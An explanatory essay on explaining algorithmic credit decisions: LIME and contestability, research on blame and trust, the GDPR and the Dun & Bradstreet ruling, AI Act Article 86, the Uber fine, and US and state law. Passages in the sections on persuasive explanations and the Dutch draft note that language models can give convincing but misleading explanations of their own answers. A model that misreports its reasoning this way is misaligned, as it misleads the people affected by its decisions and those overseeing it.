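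Designers also need to know in advance which terms people will ask about. A loan file already contains words like "income", but a security system that works from pictures of faces has only pixels. Before anyone can ask whether it discriminates by gender, its designers have to train it to connect pixels with gender, using labelled examples. Even then, discrimination is hard to test for, because the obvious test needs a second face that is identical except for gender. In a lawsuit, the relevant terms often emerge only after the event. The two sides may then agree on a substitute term, and a court may count missing records against whoever should have kept them.

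To test its model for discrimination, the bank may have to collect the very information it shouldn't use in its decisions, such as an applicant's race. A model with many inputs can discriminate by race without being given it, because other inputs can stand in for it. Such inputs are called proxies. Shopping habits alone can reveal a person's age, gender and social class, but nobody can find the proxies for age in a dataset that doesn't record age. In the example of the two ethnic groups, the bank couldn't have calculated the refusal rates without knowing who belonged to which group. Doshi-Velez and colleagues want the law to allow such collection for testing only, because otherwise a loan officer might look up an applicant's race and use it herself, even if the bank had checked that its software didn't.

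### From a true reason to a successful challenge

The argument that explanations make the bank accountable needs four premises:

1. The explanation gives the real reasons for the refusal.
2. Those reasons help the applicant show that the refusal was wrong.
3. She can take her case to a forum that is able to test what the bank tells it.
4. The forum can make the bank, and not somebody else, bear the consequences.

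The evidence on whether explanations are true is mixed. LIME's weights vary with its settings, and a language model's explanation of its answer may omit something that influenced the answer. But a bank that gives a false reason for a decision can still be held accountable if someone outside the bank can rerun the model and discover that the reason is false.

Even when people know the true reason for a decision, it is hard to show that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision and wants to know how to get a different one, for example by paying off a debt. Someone who contests a decision thinks it was a mistake and wants it reversed. Most research on explanations for people affected by decisions has been about recourse.

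Suppose LIME shows a loan applicant that asking for a bigger loan would have improved her chances, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that she has found an error in how the model treats cases near hers, but not necessarily in its decision about her. The model may be wrong about people who ask for slightly more than she did and still be right about her. The researchers reach the same conclusion about counterfactuals and anchors.

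They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- *Incorrect facts.* The applicant paid off the debt last year. With the record corrected, the model would give her 0.3 and the bank would lend.
- *Equally good models that disagree.* If the bank could just as well have chosen another model, and that one would have granted the loan, the refusal looks arbitrary.
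- *Overlooked facts that would change the answer.* She may have moved house to take a much better-paid job, which the bank's file doesn't mention.

An explanation helps her most when the bank has a fact wrong, because it shows her which entry to check. It also hints at what the bank may have overlooked. It can't show her what result the bank's other possible models would have given her.

This analysis may slightly understate the value of explanations, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside challenges to the decision-maker's own principles. The applicant might accept that people who move house default more often and still object that a bank shouldn't penalise them for it. To make that objection, she needs only a true explanation showing that the house move counted.

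She still needs someone to hear the objection. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail. Explanations deal with the first, which is that the person may not know why the decision was made. The person may also get a reason but no evidence to test it, have evidence but nowhere to take it, face an appeal body with no clear standards, or win and find that nothing changes.

Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 to see how much evidence matters. Of these, 120 had finished. A case counted as a success if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a court order or judgment for the people affected, or a formal finding against the defendant.

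| Access to evidence about the system | Successes among finished cases | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 of 51 (88%) | 1 |
| Partial | 56 of 58 (97%) | 30 |
| None | 1 of 11 (9%) | 17 |

The gap is very large, but it doesn't show that giving people evidence would make them win. Stewart says it almost certainly reflects which cases get far enough to be counted. Only 11 finished cases were without access, and one researcher did all the coding. The coding may also have widened the gap, because in borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access if the complainants could make specific, testable claims about the system and no access if their claims stayed general. Vague claims would probably have done badly regardless of access.

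The applicant would probably still struggle to win a dispute about the model if she had to rely on the bank's account of what it does. Stewart proposes giving people in her position the right to submit altered versions of their own files and see whether the outcome changes. She could then find out whether the debt mattered without hiring a lawyer or seeing the model's internals. The right would be less useful against a pattern across thousands of customers, because such a pattern can't be seen in a single file.

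Evidence isn't always enough, either. All six full-access cases that failed involved online platforms, and in each the law shielded the company from liability whatever the evidence showed.

### Who gets the blame

Even when there are consequences, they may fall on the wrong party. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post-hoc explanations could make this more likely. People judge blame partly by someone's reasons for acting, so a system that gives reasons may look like an agent that deserves blame. The people it makes decisions about may also look responsible. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan without the debt, it can sound as though she had controlled the result. A company could encourage either impression to draw attention away from its own choices. The loan officer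 may also take blame that belongs to the designers because she is closest to the decision, though Lima and colleagues mention this only briefly.

Three of the same researchers later tested part of this argument. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people. In one, 209 participants read about Taylor, a junior software developer whose job application a company's AI had rejected. The AI either gave no reason, said that Taylor lacked experience, or said that it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company deserved.

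The ordinary explanation did not significantly change anyone's share of the blame. The sexist one raised blame for the developer and the company, but not for the AI. An experiment about a hospital's AI gave broadly similar results. There was therefore little sign that explanations shift blame onto the machine. Supporters of explainable AI would hope that exposing an outrageous reason directs blame at the people behind the system, as it did here, although Lima and colleagues acknowledge that no real company would send such a letter. They didn't ask how much participants blamed Taylor, so it is still unclear whether explanations make people blame the applicant, which is probably the more important question for a bank's customers.

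The remedy Lima and colleagues proposed in 2022 was to record what people do at every stage, from the decision to commission a system to the audits after its release. They call this reviewability, an idea they take from earlier work on accountability. In the bank's case, an ombudsman would learn more about its conduct from a record of who decided to include house moves, and on what evidence, than from any list of weights.

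### Explanations that persuade

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that the law requires decision-makers to give reasons in order to improve decisions, let people challenge them, respect the people involved, and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. In their view, the explanations that AI systems give to ordinary users serve only the last of these purposes well.

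Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are most convincing when they argue that explanations don't improve a model's decisions. A judge who has to write down her reasons will probably think more carefully and worry about what her colleagues will make of them. Software that generates an explanation after the model has run has no such effect on the model. But it could affect the people who build and buy the system. The bank's managers might well drop house moves from the model if they knew that every refused customer would read about it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concede that explanations may influence the people around a system. They suspect that the effect is small, but offer no measurements.

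On challenging decisions, they argue that methods like LIME produce clues for experts to follow up, which most people would struggle to interpret. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites a similar argument by Grote and Paulo that interpreting such explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field. This is a good reason not to leave applicants to challenge decisions alone, but a much weaker objection to giving the same explanation to an ombudsman who employs a statistician.

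Wasserman Rozen and colleagues worry most that explanations are good at winning acceptance. They cite research in which people were more likely to comply with a computer's request if it came with an empty justification, and they note that language models can write convincing explanations for wrong answers. The bank and the refused applicant want different things, and the bank chooses which explanation she hears, so the explanation might protect the bank from challenge.

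*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a 2026 press release from UCD Smurfit School, describes an experiment on 859 UK adults by researchers at the school and at Trinity College Dublin. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group heard how the AI worked in general, another heard how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

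On seven-point scales, explanations raised cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) from 2.82 to 4.22 and affective trust, the emotional side of that confidence, from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with the general explanation and 4.33 with the explanation of the recommendation. Explanations seem to have raised trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

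The researchers see this as good news for courts. Losing a case is easier to accept if the court explains its decision, and people who understand a ruling may drop appeals they would have lost anyway. Explanations also have some value whether or not anyone appeals. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says they signal respect for people's need to understand the decision.

The same figures also fit the fear that explanations reduce scrutiny. An appeal is how a losing party gets a higher court to question a ruling, so with fewer appeals, rulings have to be justified less often. A little worryingly, the general explanation of the AI reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the explanation of the recommendation, which reduced it by 0.93. Knowing how a system works in general may be a fair reason to trust it more, but someone can't tell from that knowledge, or from feeling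 respected, whether the system made a mistake in her case.

Nobody in the study had actually lost a case, and if the scale ran from 1 to 7, the average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint in every group, so the effect shouldn't be exaggerated. The reported results also don't separate sound rulings from unsound ones, so we can't tell from them which of the two readings is right. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a ruling with a serious mistake in it, such as a debt that had already been paid, and counting how many people in each group still wanted to appeal.

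## What the law requires people to be told

What the loan applicant can find out about her refusal, and what she can do with the information, depends largely on where she lives. In the European Union, her rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. In the United States, they come from a 1970s credit law. Colorado and California will add duties about automated decisions in January 2027.

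### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a system makes with no human involvement. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

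Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but a recital can't create a right by itself.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would in effect create a right to explanation. A year later Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it contained no such right. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it in the preamble. They also argued that Article 15 required only a general account of how a system works, which a company can give before it makes any decision. If they were right, the bank could tell all its customers that it considers debts, income and time at an address, and would not have to tell the refused applicant anything more.

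The opposing argument, made by State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) in *The explanation dialogues*, is that people can't properly contest a decision without an explanation of the reasons for it. Brkan and Bonnet, in *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation*, derive a right to an explanation from several provisions read together. France and Hungary avoided the need to infer this right by writing it explicitly into their national laws.

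Early official guidance didn't settle much. A body of EU data protection authorities advised that a lender must be able to explain a credit score and the rationale for it. But in the guidance's example, as State and colleagues quote it, the lender also tells the customer that scoring helps it lend fairly and that it regularly tests its methods for bias. A refused customer couldn't use these reassurances to contest the refusal.

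### The ruling on a €10 phone contract

The EU's highest court answered most of the question on 27 February 2025. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK about the logic involved. The company had told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to say no more, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new.

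Another problem was that the information CK received showed that she had very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy enough for a €10 monthly payment.

CK challenged the city's refusal, and the Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should get her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers. The court asked whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

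In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Its main reason was that people need to understand a decision before they can contest it. A company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It must do this even if its system is complicated.

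Giving people an algorithm or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. This would answer one of the three questions that Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought an explanation should address. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had argued that the right did not exist, had also helped introduce this kind of explanation to the field.

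The Court also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. This helps accountability because a regulator or judge can examine material that the company would never show a customer.

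The Court gave CK less help with checking the explanation. The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation has to be true, and the Court added that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why its two results differed. But it didn't adopt the expert's list or give CK another way to test what the company told her. In practice, she would have to persuade an authority or a court to investigate. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the European Union, notes that the Court only interprets the law, so the Vienna court still had to decide what CK should receive.

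Dun & Bradstreet wasn't the company that refused the contract, so each company might have been able to blame the other. An earlier ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA addresses this problem. As the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. It is less clear how this applies to the bank, which produces its own score and shows it to a loan officer. If the officer really decides for herself, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, and the bank could argue that the applicant has no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

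### Testing the applicant's explanation against the ruling

Suppose the bank had no loan officer and sent the applicant only LIME's result, "unpaid debt 0.52, recent house move 0.52". The result lists the two facts that mattered, so it partly shows her which data the bank used.

The list does worse as a description of the procedure "actually applied", because the 0.52 comes from LIME's simplified formula, which doesn't show how the two facts interact. A customer is also unlikely to know what 0.52 means, so the list isn't very intelligible, even though it's much shorter than an algorithm.

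The bank could do better by running its model on altered copies of her file, as the Court suggested. With a cut-off of 0.5, it could then write: "Our system refused your application because your record shows both an unpaid debt and a recent house move. With only one of these, and everything else the same, it would have approved the loan." This explanation is short and exactly true of the model, and she could act on it. The bank shouldn't work out the second sentence from LIME's formula, because the formula and the model can give different results for the altered files.

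A true statement about how different data would have changed a decision can still mislead by leaving things out. The bank could write only that she would have got the loan without the debt, and she would never learn that the bank penalises people for moving house. That letter would follow the Court's suggestion, but it probably wouldn't meet the Court's broader requirement to let her understand which data the bank had used.

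State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge explanations of this kind. They invented a bank that used a random forest to decide on loans, and explained its decisions with SHAP and with two methods that show how different data would have changed the outcome. Nine experts completed a questionnaire as the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers interviewed six legal professionals. The participants found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and State and colleagues couldn't say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on compliance depended heavily on whether an explanation would help customers exercise their rights.

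Only nine people took part, and they did so before the Court ruled. The ruling may make the methods based on altered data look better than they did then. It supports SHAP much less, because a chart of contributions doesn't tell the applicant what would have changed the result.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk, gives people a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on output from a "high-risk" system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act lists the uses that may count as high-risk, including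 assessing people's creditworthiness.

The biggest difference from the GDPR is that Article 86 also applies when a human makes the decision, so the bank couldn't avoid it by having a loan officer look at the 0.9 and issue the refusal. But the article covers only the listed uses, except critical infrastructure, and it gives no right to contest the decision or have a human reconsider it. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a customer whose refusal was fully automatic would normally rely on the GDPR.

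It is unclear when this right starts. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but amendments have postponed many of its duties. According to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, the requirements for the listed high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. Those requirements are in Chapter III, but Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading the earlier date still applies to it.

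However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody can use the right yet. The applicant could answer that legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 would have said so explicitly. Courts may have to settle this, and even if they agree with her, she may not get much of an explanation before December 2027, because Chapter III also contains developers' duties to give banks the information they would need to explain a system.

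### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making unlawful automated decisions about its drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the deactivation became permanent if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The authority found that Uber had broken the rules on automated decisions and had told drivers too little about those decisions.

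Sterling reported for Reuters that only one GDPR fine had been larger than Uber's, a €1.2 billion penalty for Meta over data transfers (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber's fine was almost 2% of its worldwide turnover in 2025, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve (*€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. The company told the Associated Press that it had dropped the policies years ago and that its current process includes human reviews and a chance to appeal (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026).

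The case shows that breaking Article 22 can be very expensive, but it gives little guidance on what a good explanation looks like, because the central problem was that no human took part in the decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an account by the French regulator that first received the complaint, mentions that Uber had already been fined €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers. The much larger fine of €825 million in this case suggests that the Dutch authority treats a lack of human involvement as more serious than a failure to inform, although the cases may differ in other ways.

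Enforcement was also slow. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, and the complaint, made on behalf of more than 170 drivers, reached the French regulator in 2020. A driver who lost his income in 2019 would have waited seven years for this decision, and the fine doesn't compensate him.

### The Dutch draft on explanations

The same Dutch authority had published draft guidance on explanations in April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of explanation. Usually before it makes a decision, an organisation should give everyone a general explanation of the types of data it may use and how much each factor tends to count. If a person asks, it should also give her a specific explanation of the decision about her, including her data, the weight of each factor in her case and any intermediate scores. The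 authority recommends starting with a short overview and letting people click through to the details.

PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) gives some of the draft's examples. A bad letter tells a customer, "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1." A better one tells him that the size of the loan he asked for contributed most to the refusal. That is clearer, but he still doesn't know how much smaller the loan would have had to be to be approved.

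In a Finnish case described in the draft, a man asked why a lender had automatically refused him and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. A list of weights might have hinted that sex and language affected the decision, but few people could miss it in the fuller answer he received.

The draft mentions LIME and SHAP as ways to calculate the weight of each factor, but warns that organisations may need to add other information. It relies on an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough. That study may be the one by State and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as independent support for their finding.

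The authority sees no adequate technique for explaining the most opaque models. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) gives large neural networks as an example and concludes that organisations using them for automated decisions are unlikely to meet their duty to explain. The draft tells organisations to check, before using a system, whether they can explain it.

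This is stricter than the Court's ruling seems to require. The bank can run any model, however opaque, on altered copies of a file and report what would have changed the result. The authority could reply that a few such results don't describe the procedure of a model with hundreds of interacting factors. For example, the applicant might learn that clearing her debt would have helped, without learning that it would have hurt her if her income had been slightly higher. That omission matters if she is planning her next application, but much less if she only wants to show that she has already paid the debt.

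In the draft, the authority also rejects asking a language model to explain itself, which is the easiest way to get an explanation. If a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer without describing how it produced it. The authority reasons that a model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. This claim is a little too broad, since Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations help predict their answers. But some of those explanations were highly misleading, so the authority is right that a bank shouldn't send customers a model's explanation as the reasons for a decision.

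These rules are a draft, and the consultation closed on 26 May 2026. The authority planned to publish its guidance later in the year, according to CPDP's conference announcement *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, normally give a lender 30 days after it receives a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that her score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards.

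The reasons must be ones the lender actually used. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, this applies even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with credit, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. A recent house move is similar, and the standard sample form lists "length of residence" as a reason. But a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The bank could therefore send the applicant a notice that lists little more than "delinquent credit obligations" and "length of residence". She would learn that her house move counted against her, but not that she would have got the loan without it.

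The commentary doesn't prescribe one method for choosing the principal reasons, so a lender could use LIME or SHAP to help. It describes some acceptable methods, such as picking the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. But different methods often give different reasons, and a lender could pick the method with the least embarrassing results.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, issued guidance that a lender can't leave out the reasons on the grounds that its model is too complex to explain. The Act itself requires specific reasons, so an agency couldn't abolish that duty by changing its guidance.

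Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes the notice more useful. If the lender relied on a credit report when it refused the application, it has to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes, such as a debt listed as unpaid that she has already paid.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, in May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about lending, jobs, housing and other important services, so it can apply even if a human makes the final decision. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an organisation has 30 days after an adverse decision to give the affected person a plain-language description of the technology's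 role. That person can then ask for their data, correct factual errors and request a meaningful human review.

A description of the technology's role could be much vaguer than a reason. "We used an automated score to help assess your application" might be accurate, but she might learn almost nothing from it. The attorney general has to adopt rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027, and how much people are told will depend heavily on those rules. The attorney general also enforces the law, and until 2030 must give an organisation 60 days to fix any violation that it can fix. The law doesn't create a new right for individuals to sue, and it exempts some organisations to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations.

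The duties start on 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company x.AI delays them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business must tell people before it uses the technology on them, and must usually let them opt out unless they can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Anyone who asks is entitled to information about the system's logic and how the business used its output in their case, although the business may withhold trade secrets.

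These rules will probably do little for a bank's customers, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law covers. That includes most of what a bank collects for a personal loan. The applicant would have to rely mainly on the federal credit rules.

### What the applicant can do with each explanation

| Law | What she can find out | What she can do next |
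|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for fully automated decisions | Which of her data the bank used and how | Bring in a human, contest the decision, complain to a regulator or go to court |
| AI Act, Article 86, for listed high-risk uses | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complain to a regulator, but Article 86 itself gives no right to a new decision |
| US federal credit law | The principal reasons for the refusal | Correct her credit report, apply again, or sue if the lender broke the law |
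| Colorado, from January 2027 | The technology's role, and her data on request | Correct errors and request human review |
| California, from January 2027 | The system's logic and how the business used its output | Opt out beforehand or, at some businesses, appeal to a human |

If the bank's record wrongly shows an unpaid debt, the American notice may help her almost as much as a European explanation. It identifies the debt, so she can correct the credit report it came from without knowing how the model works.

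If the record is correct but she objects to losing a loan because she moved house, the GDPR gives her the most help, provided the decision was fully automated. It lets her put her objection to a human and contest the result. Colorado's human review might also help, but only if she finds out that the move counted against her. Under American credit law, the lender has to name the move as a reason but has no general duty to reconsider.

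Stewart proposes letting people submit altered copies of their own files to see what the model does with them, but none of these laws lets her do that. The Court of Justice came closest when it suggested that companies tell people how the result would have changed with different data, but the bank would still choose which data to change, run the model and report the results.
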